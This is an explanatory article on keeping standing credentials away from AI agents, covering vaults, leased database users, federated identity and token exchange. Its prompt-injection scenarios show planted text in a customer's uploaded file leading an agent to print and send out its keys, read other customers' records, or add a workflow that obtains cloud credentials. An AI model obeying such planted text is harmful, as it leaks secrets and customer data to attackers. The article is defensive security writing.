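# Removing standing secrets from AI agents: vaults, federated identity and credential brokers

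## What a standing secret is, and what changes when a language model holds it

AI agents are programs in which a large language model decides what to do next and other software does it. Agents do much of their work on other machines, where they query company databases, download files from cloud storage, or change code on GitHub, the code-hosting service. Each of these services requires proof that the caller is allowed to act. The usual proof is a standing secret, a password or key that someone created once and that remains valid for months or years. Standing secrets were a problem for security teams long before language models, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that exposed long-term credentials are still the top entry point for attackers in the incidents its customer response team sees. An agent differs from earlier holders of these secrets because it reads text from strangers and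 chooses its actions based on what it has read. Engineers have proposed several ways to let agents reach these services without a standing secret, but they disagree about how much these methods improve security.

### Credentials, scopes and permissions

A credential is anything a service accepts as proof that a caller may act. An AWS access key, for example, consists of a key ID (AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE is the sample in AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users*) and a longer secret key that a program uses to sign its requests.

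A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for such tokens, says the holder need not prove possession of a cryptographic key. The token travels as a line in the request, `Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM` in the standard's sample, and anyone who copies the line gets the same access as the original caller. An AWS access key works differently, because its secret part signs the request and is not sent with it. However, a thief who reads that secret part from a disk gets as much access as one who copies a bearer token.

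A token's scope is the set of actions it covers. On GitHub, a user can create a personal access token, a string that stands in for a password, and give it the scope `admin:org`, which covers the administration of an organization. A scope limits what the token can do but doesn't add to its owner's permissions. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the token gives no administrative access if its owner has none. Under the OAuth standard, a server should refuse a request beyond the token's scope with the error `insufficient_scope`.

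A credential's time to live is how long it stays valid after a service issues it. In Jones and Hardt's sample response, the access token has an `expires_in` value of 3600 seconds, or one hour. The response also includes a refresh token, which the client can later exchange for a new access token. A client whose access token expires in an hour may therefore still hold a longer-lasting credential.

A standing secret is a credential that stays valid between tasks until someone revokes or replaces it. A database account's password is a common example. In the PostgreSQL database, an administrator can set a password's expiry date with the optional `VALID UNTIL` clause (PostgreSQL's *CREATE ROLE*). Without that clause, the password never expires (*CREATE ROLE* in Crunchy Data's copy of the manual).

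A standing permission is a right to act that persists between tasks, even when each credential used to exercise it is short-lived. According to the PostgreSQL manual, for example, a password's expiry date applies only to the password, not to the role (the database's word for an account). If a role's password expires on Friday, the role still has its right to read the customer table on Saturday, and anyone who logs in to it another way, such as with a certificate, can use that right. An organization can therefore remove all its standing secrets and leave its standing permissions unchanged.

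### How a key reaches the model

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and one or more language models, with a memory and a set of tools for acting on its environment. The agent works in a loop. At each step, the model reads its context, which consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps. It then writes a tool call, such as a shell command. A surrounding program, called the framework, runs the command, often inside a sandbox, which is an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. The framework then adds the output to the context for the next step. Memory is whatever the framework saves from one session for use in another.

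Developers of conventional software fix most of its workflow in advance, whereas an agent can determine its workflow at run time from the input it receives. Kim and colleagues count this among the main differences between the two, and it may be the one that matters most for credentials. A billing program with a database password runs the queries its developers wrote, while an agent with the same password runs whatever query the model composes after reading a customer's email.

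The model only produces text. A tool makes the network connection, so the key has to be stored where the tool can find it, usually in a configuration file or an environment variable (a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts). AWS's *Secure access keys* urges customers to avoid long-term keys, but tells those who must have them to keep them out of their code and in a credentials file or environment variables. This advice is reasonable for a program whose developers fixed its behaviour.

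A program started by an agent framework normally inherits the framework's environment variables, as does every script that program starts. A command that lists those variables, or a forgotten debugging line, can print a key stored in them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 17,022 add-on modules for agents, reports that the framework then captures the printed output and places it in the model's context. In one module, a logging statement printed a user's Google access and refresh tokens, and a plain request to show the tokens in the output was then enough to retrieve them.

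Once a key is in the context, the framework treats it like any other text. If a company hosts the model, the framework sends the key to that company with the rest of the context at the next step. The framework may also log the key with the transcript, and a memory module may save it for later sessions. Keys can also be exposed through files. *MalTool* (2026), a paper on malicious tools, notes that users commonly keep credentials in a file named `.env`, and that a tool inherits the agent's access to the file system, including those credentials. Some products let the user block access to such files. Anthropic, for instance, documents a setting that denies its coding agent Claude Code access to `.env`, but cautions that the patterns for blocking shell commands "can be bypassed". Blocking a file also doesn't protect a key stored in an environment variable that the process has already inherited.

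### The exposure chain

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a careless paste to a compromised service into five stages. The stages below use a GitHub token as the example secret.

1. Introduction. A developer pastes the token into the chat, or leaves it in a prompt template, a notebook, a tool definition or a server's configuration.
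2. Propagation. The software around the model copies the token into the context and the conversation history, and from there into logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages.
3. Trigger. Something sets off disclosure or misuse: an attacker's instruction, a hostile response from a tool, or an ordinary mistake by the model.
4. Execution. GitHub accepts the token. If its rights are broad, the caller can read, write, delete or publish, and perhaps move on to other systems.
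5. Persistence. A long-lived bearer token goes on working outside the agent, the session and the company's own controls, so an attacker can replay it weeks later.

The best-studied trigger is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction. Kim and colleagues call the attack indirect when the attacker plants the text somewhere the agent will later retrieve it, and direct when the attacker controls part of the user's input. Both work because instructions and data reach the model as text in the same context. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which none of ten defenses proved robust, and conclude that no published defense fully prevents the attack. Designers of credential systems for agents therefore have to assume that some injections will succeed.

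They analyze the chain by where a remedy can act. A design can eliminate introduction and propagation by keeping reusable credentials out of the model's context and every part of the runtime that the agent can see. Most of the places that would have held a copy then never receive one. They argue that execution and persistence remain, because controlling who holds a secret does not determine what the holder may do with it.

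The argument is sound for execution but seems too strong for persistence, as the paper's own threat ratings suggest. Kenney and colleagues score each threat by multiplying likelihood by impact, both on five-point scales, before and after moving the secret to a vault outside the agent. The score for replay of long-lived tokens falls from 20 to 8, while the score for a connection with too many rights falls only from 20 to 15. A token that never enters the agent cannot leak from it, which removes one source of tokens to replay, but anyone who steals the token from the vault can still use it. The scores are judgments by Corvic AI researchers about their own company's vault, so they are useful for ranking the threats but not as measurements.

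### One task, three stored keys

A single task makes the designs easier to compare. A customer of a software company reports that an import fails. The company's agent must read the customer's record in a PostgreSQL database, fetch the file the customer uploaded to AWS cloud storage, and open a pull request on GitHub, which is a proposed code change that other developers can review before accepting it. If the agent uses a stored key for each system, it holds the following:

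| Access | What the task needs | Stored key | How long it lasts | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | One customer's record | Role name and password | For all time, unless an administrator set an expiry date | Every query open to the role |
| Cloud storage | One file | AWS access key | Until someone revokes it | Everything open to the key's owner |
| GitHub | One new branch and one pull request | Personal access token | Until its expiry date, if it has one | Changes to every repository within its reach |

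How much the last column contains depends on how careful the administrator is. GitHub, for example, offers classic and fine-grained personal access tokens. A classic token reaches all its owner's personal repositories and every repository in the organizations that the owner can access. A fine-grained token can be limited to chosen repositories and permissions. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, but only a classic token can write to a public repository that belongs to neither the user nor the user's organizations. Fine-grained tokens can be set never to expire unless the organization forbids it. GitHub removes tokens that go unused for a year, but this doesn't affect a token that an agent uses every day.

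Even GitHub's template for updating code and opening a pull request includes more access than the job requires. It grants write access to the repository's contents, to pull requests, and to workflow files, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically. According to its description, users should remove the workflow permission if they don't need it. Write access to the contents may also let the agent change the main branch without a pull request, unless the repository's rules prevent that.

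A careful administrator could issue much more limited keys than those in the table, such as a database role that can read one table, an AWS user with access to one storage folder, or a GitHub token for one repository with a 30-day expiry. But the administrator creates these keys before anybody knows which customer will complain, so they have to cover every customer the agent might serve and can't be limited to one record and one file. If the agent does this work for ten minutes a day, its keys are also valid but unused more than 99 percent of the time.

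### Extraction and misuse

Suppose the customer is an attacker, and has written instructions for the agent into the uploaded file. Two quite different harms can follow.

In extraction, the planted text tells the agent to list its environment variables and send them to a web address. The attacker now has the database password, the AWS key and the GitHub token, and can try them from another computer, with other software, long after the agent has finished. The harm ends when the credentials expire or are revoked. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* states that a revoked token can no longer authenticate requests and cannot be restored. AWS customers can also make a stolen key less useful by writing policies that accept it only from expected networks.

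In misuse, the attacker never sees the credential but gets the agent to use it. The planted text contains instructions to read other customers' records and copy them into the pull request description, where the attacker can read them if the repository is public. The database and GitHub receive valid requests from the expected caller on the expected network. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding agents are especially exposed to this problem because they inherit the user's files, credentials and network access, then accept text from repositories and issue trackers as though it were harmless data.

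Theft and misuse of a credential call for different remedies. A short time to live limits what a thief can do with an extracted token, but it does little to prevent misuse, because the agent still has a valid token when it goes wrong. Moving the key out of the model's reach also does little to prevent misuse. The defenses against misuse are narrower permissions, a check on each operation by something other than the model, and human approval for dangerous operations.

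Misuse is also more limited than extraction, because it lasts only while the agent runs and reaches only what the agent's tools can do. An attacker who extracts a key can use its full scope, at any speed, for as long as the key stays valid. Stopping extraction is therefore worthwhile even if misuse continues. However, misuse can lead to extraction. For example, an attacker could persuade an agent with write access to workflow files to add a script that sends out the repository's stored secrets.

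### The positions

The proposals differ in what they take away from the agent. Vaults keep secrets in one guarded service, which can create a credential for a single task and delete it when the lease ends. Federated identity removes the stored key. The platform that runs the agent confirms the agent's identity, and the target returns a temporary credential. AWS already recommends this for hosted services that build and deploy software. Supporters of credential brokers, including Kenney and colleagues, want the agent to hold no usable credential and a service outside its environment to make or complete the authenticated call. Some protocols authorize each operation separately, so permission to read one customer's record doesn't extend to the next. Critics reply that an agent without any secret can still misuse valid permissions, and that effort should go into those permissions.

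An organization can combine vaults, federated identity and credential brokers. In the customer's case, a broker could prove its identity to a vault by federation, lease a database password that lasts five minutes, and send the pull request to GitHub only after a separate check has approved that one call.

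## Vaults that lease credentials for a task

A vault is a service that stores secrets encrypted, or creates them on demand, and releases them under a policy. HashiCorp Vault is a widely used example. 1Password, better known for its password manager, is extending its vault from people to machines and agents. Both companies want an agent to request a credential when a task begins, instead of keeping one in a file.

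### The makers' case

When many programs share one key, the database log records only that an account with a name like `svc-genai-myapp` read the data, so after an incident investigators can't tell which user's session or which prompt caused it. HashiCorp proposes giving each session its own credential, so that every log entry can be traced to one session. This also makes cleanup easier, because an administrator can cancel a hijacked agent's credential without changing a password that ten other programs depend on.

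Leasing credentials also saves labour. Somebody has to replace a stored key from time to time, find every copy and repair whatever breaks. HashiCorp reports that Canva, the design-software company, had to divert significant engineering hours to every large-scale rotation of its secrets. Companies therefore put the work off, and keys stay valid for months. A vault can replace credentials automatically, and because it issued them, it can also cancel them together. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* gives the example `vault lease revoke -prefix aws/`, which cancels all the AWS keys that Vault has issued under that path.

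These are a seller's arguments, but they follow from how the system works, not from the seller's figures. The point about logs may be the most valuable for agents because it applies to misuse of credentials as well as their extraction. If planted text makes the agent read other customers' records, investigators can start from a log entry tied to one session.

### Envelope encryption

A vault gathers secrets that a company previously had scattered over many files, so it has to withstand the theft of its own disk. The standard technique is envelope encryption, which uses two layers of keys. To store the GitHub token from the customer's case, a vault generates a random data key and encrypts the token with it. It then encrypts the data key with a master key, which it keeps elsewhere, often in dedicated hardware. Only two results go onto the disk:

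`E(data key, token)` and `E(master key, data key)`

To read a stored token, the vault decrypts the data key with the master key, then decrypts the token with the data key. A thief who copies the disk or a backup cannot decrypt the data key or the token without the master key.

This arrangement makes the master key easier to protect and replace. The master key encrypts only other keys, each typically 32 bytes long, so it can stay in a device that never handles the data. To replace the master key, a company re-encrypts the data keys but not the stored data. Vault 2.0.0 extended the technique to customers' own data in April 2026, according to HashiCorp's *Vault 2.x release notes* (2026). Applications encrypt and decrypt the data locally, while Vault protects the data keys.

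A vault's encryption protects a secret only while it is stored. When an approved caller requests the GitHub token, the vault decrypts it and returns it, and anyone who then steals the token can use it as easily as one stolen from a `.env` file.

### The life of a dynamic secret

For some systems, a vault can improve on storing a lasting secret by creating one on request. HashiCorp's *Understand static and dynamic secrets* distinguishes static secrets, which stay the same until somebody changes them, from dynamic secrets, which do not exist until a caller reads them. PostgreSQL suits dynamic secrets well because an administrator can create and delete its users with ordinary SQL commands.

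The administrator does some preparation once. Vault needs a database account with enough rights to create other users, and a template for creating them. For the support agent in the customer's case, the template might be:

```sql
CREATE ROLE "{{name}}" LOGIN PASSWORD '{{password}}' VALID UNTIL '{{expiration}}';
GRANT support_read TO "{{name}}";
```

Vault fills in the fields in double brackets for each request. `support_read` is a role that can read the customer table and do nothing else. The administrator also chooses how long each user may exist. HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets for database credential management* uses a default of one hour and a maximum of 24 hours in its worked example. When the customer's complaint arrives, the following steps take place.

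1. Authentication. The agent, or a tool working for it, proves its identity to Vault and receives a Vault token for its further requests.
2. Policy. The tool asks to read the path `database/creds/support`. Vault looks up the policies attached to the token and refuses the request unless they allow it.
3. Creation. Vault logs in to PostgreSQL with its own account and runs the template. The database now has a new user with a random name and password.
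4. Lease. Vault returns the name, the password and a lease ID, and the hour begins. If the administrator has switched on auditing, Vault logs the request.
5. Use. The tool logs in to the database and reads the customer's record. If the work takes longer than expected, the tool can ask Vault to renew the lease, up to the maximum.
6. Deletion. When the lease runs out, or when someone revokes it earlier, Vault deletes the database user.

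A renewed lease runs from the time of the request, not from the end of the current lease. A tool that finishes with about fifty minutes left can therefore shorten its lease by requesting a one-minute renewal. Renewing requires access to Vault, so a thief who has only the database password can't extend the lease. According to HashiCorp, if an administrator revokes a Vault token, Vault also revokes every lease created with it.

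Vault can delete the user only if it can reach the database. In case it can't, the template sets an expiry date, after which PostgreSQL rejects the password even if Vault is offline, as HashiCorp notes. The date applies only to the password, so the account stays in the database until Vault or an administrator removes it.

A lease shortens how long the agent can read the customer table, perhaps from years to an hour. It doesn't limit the agent to one customer's row, because the administrator still writes the template in advance. In HashiCorp's worked example, the new user can read every table in the database's public schema.

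### Storing and rotating a key instead

Many systems can't create an account for each request, but a vault can still store a fixed credential for them and replace it on a schedule, which is called rotation. Rotation limits how long a stolen copy works, but the interval is usually much longer than a lease. For certain accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the shortest interval that HashiCorp supports is 30 days. A thief who copies a credential at a random moment in a 30-day cycle can use it for another 15 days on average, compared with half an hour for a one-hour lease that nobody renews.

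Rotated credentials also tend to have several users. In *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, Lynch and Panchal warn that sessions may share one, which makes the log harder to interpret. Dynamic credentials solve this, but the agent can't begin work while Vault is down, and each session adds connections to the database. Rotation causes problems at the changeover, when some programs still have the old password. Vault 2.2.0, which HashiCorp dates to 15 October 2026, eases this on Azure by preparing the next credential before the current one expires.

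Vault does not lease secrets that it only stores. Its key-value store returns the same GitHub token to every approved caller until somebody replaces it. Revoking a caller's access to the store does not revoke a token the caller has already read. In the customer's case, Vault could lease the database user and the AWS key, but a personal access token in the key-value store would remain a standing secret.

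### Carrying the user's identity to the vault

An agent usually works for a user, and a vault that checks only the agent's identity will give it the same rights whoever that user is. Lynch and Panchal describe HashiCorp's recommended way to pass the user's identity along. For example, an employee called Bob signs in through Microsoft Entra ID, an identity service. Entra issues a JSON Web Token, a signed text that lists facts about a person or program, in this case Bob's name and the groups he belongs to. The web application sends this token to the agent with Bob's request.

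The agent then returns to Entra, proves its own identity, and trades Bob's token for a new one meant for a single tool. This step is called token exchange, and the new token can have a different audience, scope or named actor. Its `aud` field identifies the tool that may accept it, `azp` identifies the agent that requested it, and `preferred_username` and `groups` describe Bob. The tool runs on a separate server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The tool presents the token to Vault, which checks `aud` and `azp` against the values the administrator set, translates Bob's groups into policies, and leases a database user.

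The model never has to receive the database password in this arrangement. It chooses the tool, and the tool server fetches the password, runs the query and returns the rows. Each component also logs the same correlation ID, a label for the request, so an investigator can trace the request from Bob's prompt to Vault's lease. The log contains the leased user name and password only as hashes.

The sample logs also show credentials that permit more than the task requires. Bob's prompt is "list all products", but Vault leases him a database user from the path `database/creds/readwrite` because he has the read-write policy. In the sample token exchange, the agent requests permission to read products and receives a token that also permits writing and deleting them. If planted text reached the agent during Bob's harmless request, and the tool offered a way to change data, the credential would allow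 the change. Restricting the agent to Bob's permissions is a real improvement on a shared account, but those permissions can still exceed what his request needs.

HashiCorp has also published a smaller demonstration, in which employees query a PostgreSQL database in plain language. Each chat session gets its own database credential, which expires after five minutes. The company describes this code as "not production-ready".

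### Native agent support in Vault

HashiCorp has since built a tighter limit into the product itself. It first offered the features to selected customers through an early-access program. According to the release notes, they entered public beta with version 2.0.3 on 17 June 2026 and became generally available with version 2.1.0 on 1 September. They require a Vault Enterprise license or a cluster on HCP Vault Dedicated, HashiCorp's hosted service.

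An administrator enters each agent in a registry and can attach ceiling policies, which set the most that the agent may do on anyone's behalf. The agent no longer logs in to Vault separately. It sends a token from the company's identity provider with every request, and the token has a field called `authorization_details` that lists exact paths and operations. The format comes from RFC 9396, an internet standard for Rich Authorization Requests. Vault rejects a request that lacks the field, HashiCorp explains, unless an administrator has made it optional. When the agent acts for a user, its rights are the overlap of three sets:

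*allowed = user's policies ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ authorization details*

A ceiling or a list of details can only remove rights, so a mistake in either can't give the agent more rights than the user has.

HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* demonstrates the rule with a coding agent that reviews pull requests for a developer named Danielle. She can read and write both repository tokens and production passwords, but the agent's ceiling allows it only to read repository tokens. Vault releases the GitHub token when the authorization details specify exactly the token's path. It blocks the agent from overwriting the token or reading a production password, because the ceiling forbids both. It also denies the GitHub token to an agent whose authorization details list only the production password, even though Danielle's policies and the ceiling would both allow the read. The log entry for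 the successful request records Danielle's policy, the agent's ceiling policy and the exact authorization details.

This partly fits the credential to the task, which the arrangement with Bob didn't do. However, the ceiling applies only when an agent acts for a user. An agent that works unattended has its own baseline policies, narrowed by the claims in its token, so a company with many such agents has to write those policies carefully. The identity provider also sets how long the token lasts. According to the tutorial, tokens last minutes, but a test token printed in it is valid for 24 hours. Flaws in Vault's code can also weaken the checks. On 7 October 2026 HashiCorp fixed an inconsistency in Vault's policy evaluation that might have let requests bypass a rule denying access.

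### 1Password's delivery to a running process

1Password's integration with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works with existing secrets and lets a developer refer to one in the vault without showing Codex its value. 1Password claims in Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation* that it injects the secret at run time into a process the user has authorized, never writes it to disk, and makes it available only until that execution or session ends. In a demonstration, Codex builds an online bookstore that takes payments through Stripe. The developer enters the Stripe key into 1Password outside Codex, and the code contains only a placeholder.

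This keeps the key out of the prompt, the source code and the plain-text `.env` file. But the running program, which Codex wrote, has the real key. If planted text leads Codex to add a line that prints the key, the key can reach the model's context, as in the add-on modules that Chen and colleagues studied. A user who approves the process would have to notice that line to prevent this.

The Stripe key also remains valid at Stripe after the session ends. Vault ends a database lease by deleting the user, but 1Password only takes back a copy of the key. Malnick (2026), in *Introducing 1Password Credential Broker*, acknowledges the same limit in a related 1Password service. A database password that the service delivers may stay valid for a long time, and the first release doesn't rotate passwords automatically. The service does remove standing access to the vault. A job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's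 service for running scripts, proves which repository and branch it comes from and receives only the credential that the policy allows for that job, so an attacker who takes over the job can't read the rest of the vault.

The Credential Broker entered private beta on 15 June 2026, for GitHub Actions only. Malnick planned to add support for agents later in the year and make the service generally available in late 2026. The plan for agents is closer to a lease, in that they would get short-lived tokens for single tasks and no refresh token to extend their access. 1Password now lists connections for any system that issues identity tokens under OpenID Connect, a common sign-in standard, but doesn't give the service's release status.

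Leasing and run-time delivery can work together. fnox's *HashiCorp Vault* documents a small command-line tool that obtains a dynamic secret from Vault and injects it into a single command. Vault later deletes the credential, and nobody has to save it in a file.

### The first credential

An agent must prove its identity before a vault releases anything. If it does so with a stored password, the company has replaced three standing secrets with one that opens all three systems. Engineers call this first credential "secret zero". For example, fnox needs a Vault token, or a command that prints one, before it can lease anything. Lynch and Panchal set out to eliminate static credentials, but in their sample token exchange the agent identifies itself to Entra with a client secret, which is an application's password.

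HashiCorp's *Authentication for applications* offers two solutions. If the agent runs on a cloud platform, the platform can confirm the agent's identity. This is called workload identity, and it requires no stored password. For agents that run elsewhere, HashiCorp suggests a trusted orchestrator, which is software that starts other programs and already has access to Vault. The orchestrator gives each new program a role ID, comparable to a user name, and a secret ID, comparable to a password. An administrator can limit the secret ID to one login within 15 minutes, but by default it works any number of times.

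Vault can also wrap the secret ID by issuing a single-use token that can be exchanged for it within a short time, such as 60 seconds. If a thief uses the token first, the program's attempt fails, which shows administrators that someone has intercepted it. HashiCorp recommends delivering the role ID through a different channel, so that no other system has both IDs.

In a thread on HashiCorp's forum, *AppRole response wrapping without trusted orchestrator in between*, one user proposes a custom proxy to hand out the wrapped tokens, and another asks whether that would just move the secret-zero problem to the proxy. It would, because the proxy needs its own way into Vault. HashiCorp likewise warns that an attacker who controls the orchestrator may reach the applications' secrets. Moving the problem can still be worthwhile for agents, because an orchestrator that reads no email, web pages or uploaded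 files gives an attacker no opportunity for prompt injection and is therefore a safer place for a powerful credential than the agent.

Vault 2.2.0 adds another way for Linux machines to log in, using a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module. The chip ties the identity to one machine, so a login copied to another machine is less useful to a thief, and the administrator has less need to distribute a first password.

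### What the agent still receives

The main limit of leasing is that the vault still hands over a working credential. Anyone who obtains the database user name and password during the hour can log in with them. Lynch and Panchal's design keeps them on the tool server, away from the model, but many agents have no such separation. In HashiCorp's tutorial with Danielle, for example, a script puts the agent's Vault token into an environment variable, and the agent then runs `vault read` to fetch the GitHub token. That command prints the token, which normally puts it in the model's context, where an attacker can request it through planted text. HashiCorp says this setup ends persistent credential exposure. That is true of the agent's access to Vault, which lasts for one session, but the GitHub token comes from the key-value store and stays valid afterwards.

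Vault makers can reply that a properly leased credential is narrow and soon expires. This protects well against a thief who finds a database password in last week's log, because the database user it belonged to no longer exists, but less well against a thief who is present during the session. A table of 100,000 customers at one kilobyte each is 100 megabytes, which a connection carrying 10 megabytes per second can copy in ten seconds, well within the life of a five-minute password. Supporters of credential brokers dispute that a short life is enough protection.

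When a thief acts quickly, the limits on what the credential can reach matter more than its expiry. Those limits come from the administrator's template and policies, and from network rules that keep outside computers away from the database. The Vault token needs at least as much protection as the password, because a thief who has it can keep leasing new database users until the token expires, which takes one to eight hours in HashiCorp's sample configurations.

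## Federated identity in place of stored keys

The platform that starts a program can identify it. Kubernetes, which is widely used to run programs in containers, records which container image it started and under which account name. If Kubernetes signs a statement of those facts and a storage service accepts the signature, the program can get access without a password. This is called federation. One system accepts identities confirmed by another, and the two share no secret. The program relies on its workload identity, the same kind that lets it log in to a vault without a first password.

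Federation leaves no stored key to steal. The agent in the customer's case would have no AWS key in a `.env` file or in last month's transcripts, and no administrator would have to rotate one. The number of programs that need identities strengthens the case for federation. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 of them for every human one. It also cites figures showing that 45.6 percent of organizations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9 percent give agents their own identities.

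### How SPIRE identifies a program

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming programs and proving those names. A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://acme.example/support/import-agent`. The first part is the trust domain, which covers all the systems one authority vouches for, and the rest names the program. A program proves its name with a short-lived identity document called an SVID, which is either an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, or a JSON Web Token.

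SPIRE, the reference software for issuing these documents, consists of a central server and a helper process on each machine. (The helper is called an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) Before SPIRE can issue a document to a program, an administrator must register the program by entering its SPIFFE ID and the properties a process must have to receive that ID, such as a particular Kubernetes account and container image.

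1. Node attestation. When a machine starts, its helper sends the server evidence of which machine it is. On AWS, this can be a description of the virtual machine that AWS has signed. The server checks the evidence, then gives the helper its own certificate and the list of programs that may run there.
2. Workload attestation. The import agent connects to the helper through a local socket and requests an identity, without presenting any credential. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end, looks up its properties and compares them with the registered ones. A different program on the same machine can't simply request the import agent's identity, because its properties don't match.
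3. Issue. The helper creates a key pair, and the server signs a certificate that ties the public key to the SPIFFE ID. By default the certificate lasts an hour. An SVID in token form lasts five minutes.
4. Renewal. About halfway through the certificate's life, the helper obtains a new one and passes it to the program. If an administrator deletes the registration, renewal stops and the last certificate soon expires.

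Two programs with certificates can then open an encrypted connection in which each proves its identity to the other. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes a rival protocol, lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among SPIFFE's production users. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, the payments company, has combined SPIFFE with OAuth in production, and that Vault has accepted SPIFFE identities directly since version 1.21.

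SPIRE still depends on one critical secret, the server's signing key. This key is kept in a safer place than the keys it replaces, but anyone who steals it can issue any identity in the trust domain. SPIRE's checks also have a gap that matters more for agents than for ordinary software. If planted text makes the import agent run a shell command, that command normally runs in the same container, under the same account and from the same image as the agent. It can therefore obtain the agent's SVID unless the administrator has also registered the path of the permitted executable.

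This gap also affects sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a caller that proves it holds a matching key. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested tokens tied to a program's SPIFFE-style identity. As they expected, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's SVID, the document that proves that identity. They conclude that such a token is only as strong as the attestation behind it.

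### Reading the customer's file without an AWS key

Suppose the import agent runs on the company's Kubernetes cluster and has to fetch the customer's file from AWS. An administrator registers the cluster with AWS as an issuer of OpenID Connect tokens, then creates a role, which is a set of permissions with no password or key of its own. The role allows reading the folder of customer uploads, and its trust rule defines who may use it.

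First, Kubernetes signs a token and puts it in a file inside the agent's container. Its main claims, as the fields of such a token are called, are these:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://k8s.acme.example",
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:support:import-agent",
  "iat": 1791360000,
  "exp": 1791363600
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the cluster, and the audience (`aud`) is AWS's Security Token Service. The subject (`sub`) is the account named `import-agent` in the cluster's `support` area. The last two numbers are times in seconds that give the token a lifetime of one hour.

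Next, an AWS library in the agent's tool sends this token to the Security Token Service and names the role it wants. The service fetches the cluster's public keys from the issuer's address and checks the signature and the expiry time. It then compares the claims with the trust rule. The rule names the registered issuer and sets two conditions:

```json
"StringEquals": {
  "k8s.acme.example:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
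  "k8s.acme.example:sub": "system:serviceaccount:support:import-agent"
}
```

Without the issuer check, AWS would accept a token with the same subject signed by an attacker's own cluster. The audience check stops an internal billing service from presenting AWS with a token that the agent sent to the service. The subject check stops other programs on the cluster from using their own tokens to get the import agent's access.

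If everything matches, AWS returns a temporary access key, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. The session lasts an hour by default and can be as short as 15 minutes. The library signs the request for the file with these credentials and repeats the exchange when they are about to expire.

The company no longer stores an AWS key anywhere, but the agent still handles valuable data. The Kubernetes token in the file is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it within the hour can exchange it for AWS credentials from another computer. The role gives standing permission to read every customer's uploads. The caller can limit a session to one file by attaching a policy to it, since AWS then grants only what both the role and the policy allow. This helps if ordinary software makes the exchange and fills in the file name. If the agent makes the exchange itself, planted text can lead it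 to omit the policy.

### When the subject rule is too loose

A trust rule may contain wildcards, and a careless one can admit strangers. The danger is greatest when many organizations share an issuer. GitHub Actions, for example, uses one issuer address for its customers in general, so the subject has to distinguish the company's own repository from everybody else's. Suppose the company Acme lets a GitHub workflow use an AWS role:

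| Subject that the rule accepts | Who can use the role |
|---|---|
| `repo:acme/importer:ref:refs/heads/main` | Workflows on the main branch of one repository |
| `repo:acme/importer:*` | Workflows on any branch of that repository |
| `repo:acme/*` | Workflows in any of Acme's repositories |
| `repo:acme*` | Workflows of any account whose name begins with "acme", including one that an attacker creates today |
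| No subject condition | Any workflow on GitHub, if the cloud accepts such a rule |

An agent can turn the rule in the second row into a serious weakness. The support agent has to create a branch to open its pull request. If it can also write workflow files, planted text could make it add a workflow to that branch. The workflow would request a token from GitHub, satisfy the rule and receive AWS credentials before any developer had reviewed the change. The tokens would be genuine and every check would succeed, so AWS would have no failed login to report.

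Kubernetes has the same problem on a smaller scale. A rule that accepts `system:serviceaccount:support:*` admits every program in the cluster's `support` namespace, including a forgotten test program. With federation, the company has to write and review exact rules instead of guarding a key. This is better because a rule contains no secret, so colleagues can review it openly.

### Naming the user as well as the agent

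The exchange with AWS proves that the import agent requested the file, but not that Ana, a support engineer, asked the agent to look into the complaint. Token exchange, which HashiCorp uses to carry Bob's identity to Vault, can put both facts in one token.

The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies only the user, so the service that receives the token treats the agent as the user. In delegation, the token identifies both the user and the agent acting for them.

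To obtain a delegated token, the import agent sends a request to the company's authorization server, the service that issues its tokens. The request contains Ana's token as the `subject_token` and the agent's own token, which could be an SVID, as the `actor_token`. It also names the target service and the desired scope. The server validates both tokens, applies the company's policy and returns a new token such as this:

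```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.acme.example",
  "aud": "https://records.acme.example",
  "sub": "ana@acme.example",
  "scope": "customer:read",
  "exp": 1791360060,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/support/import-agent"
  }
}
```

The records service can use `sub` to decide which customers' records Ana may read, and `act` to check that the company has approved this agent for the work. It can also log both names. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind OpenID Connect, services often log an agent's call as though the user had made it, so investigators can't tell a person's mistake from an agent's.

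The standard makes the `actor_token` optional and lets the server decide whether to name the agent in the new token, so a company can adopt token exchange and still end up with impersonation. Each scope in a request also applies to every target service, so an agent that requests read and write access at both the records service and the billing service is requesting four rights. Jones and colleagues therefore advise clients to use discretion when they ask for access to several services at once.

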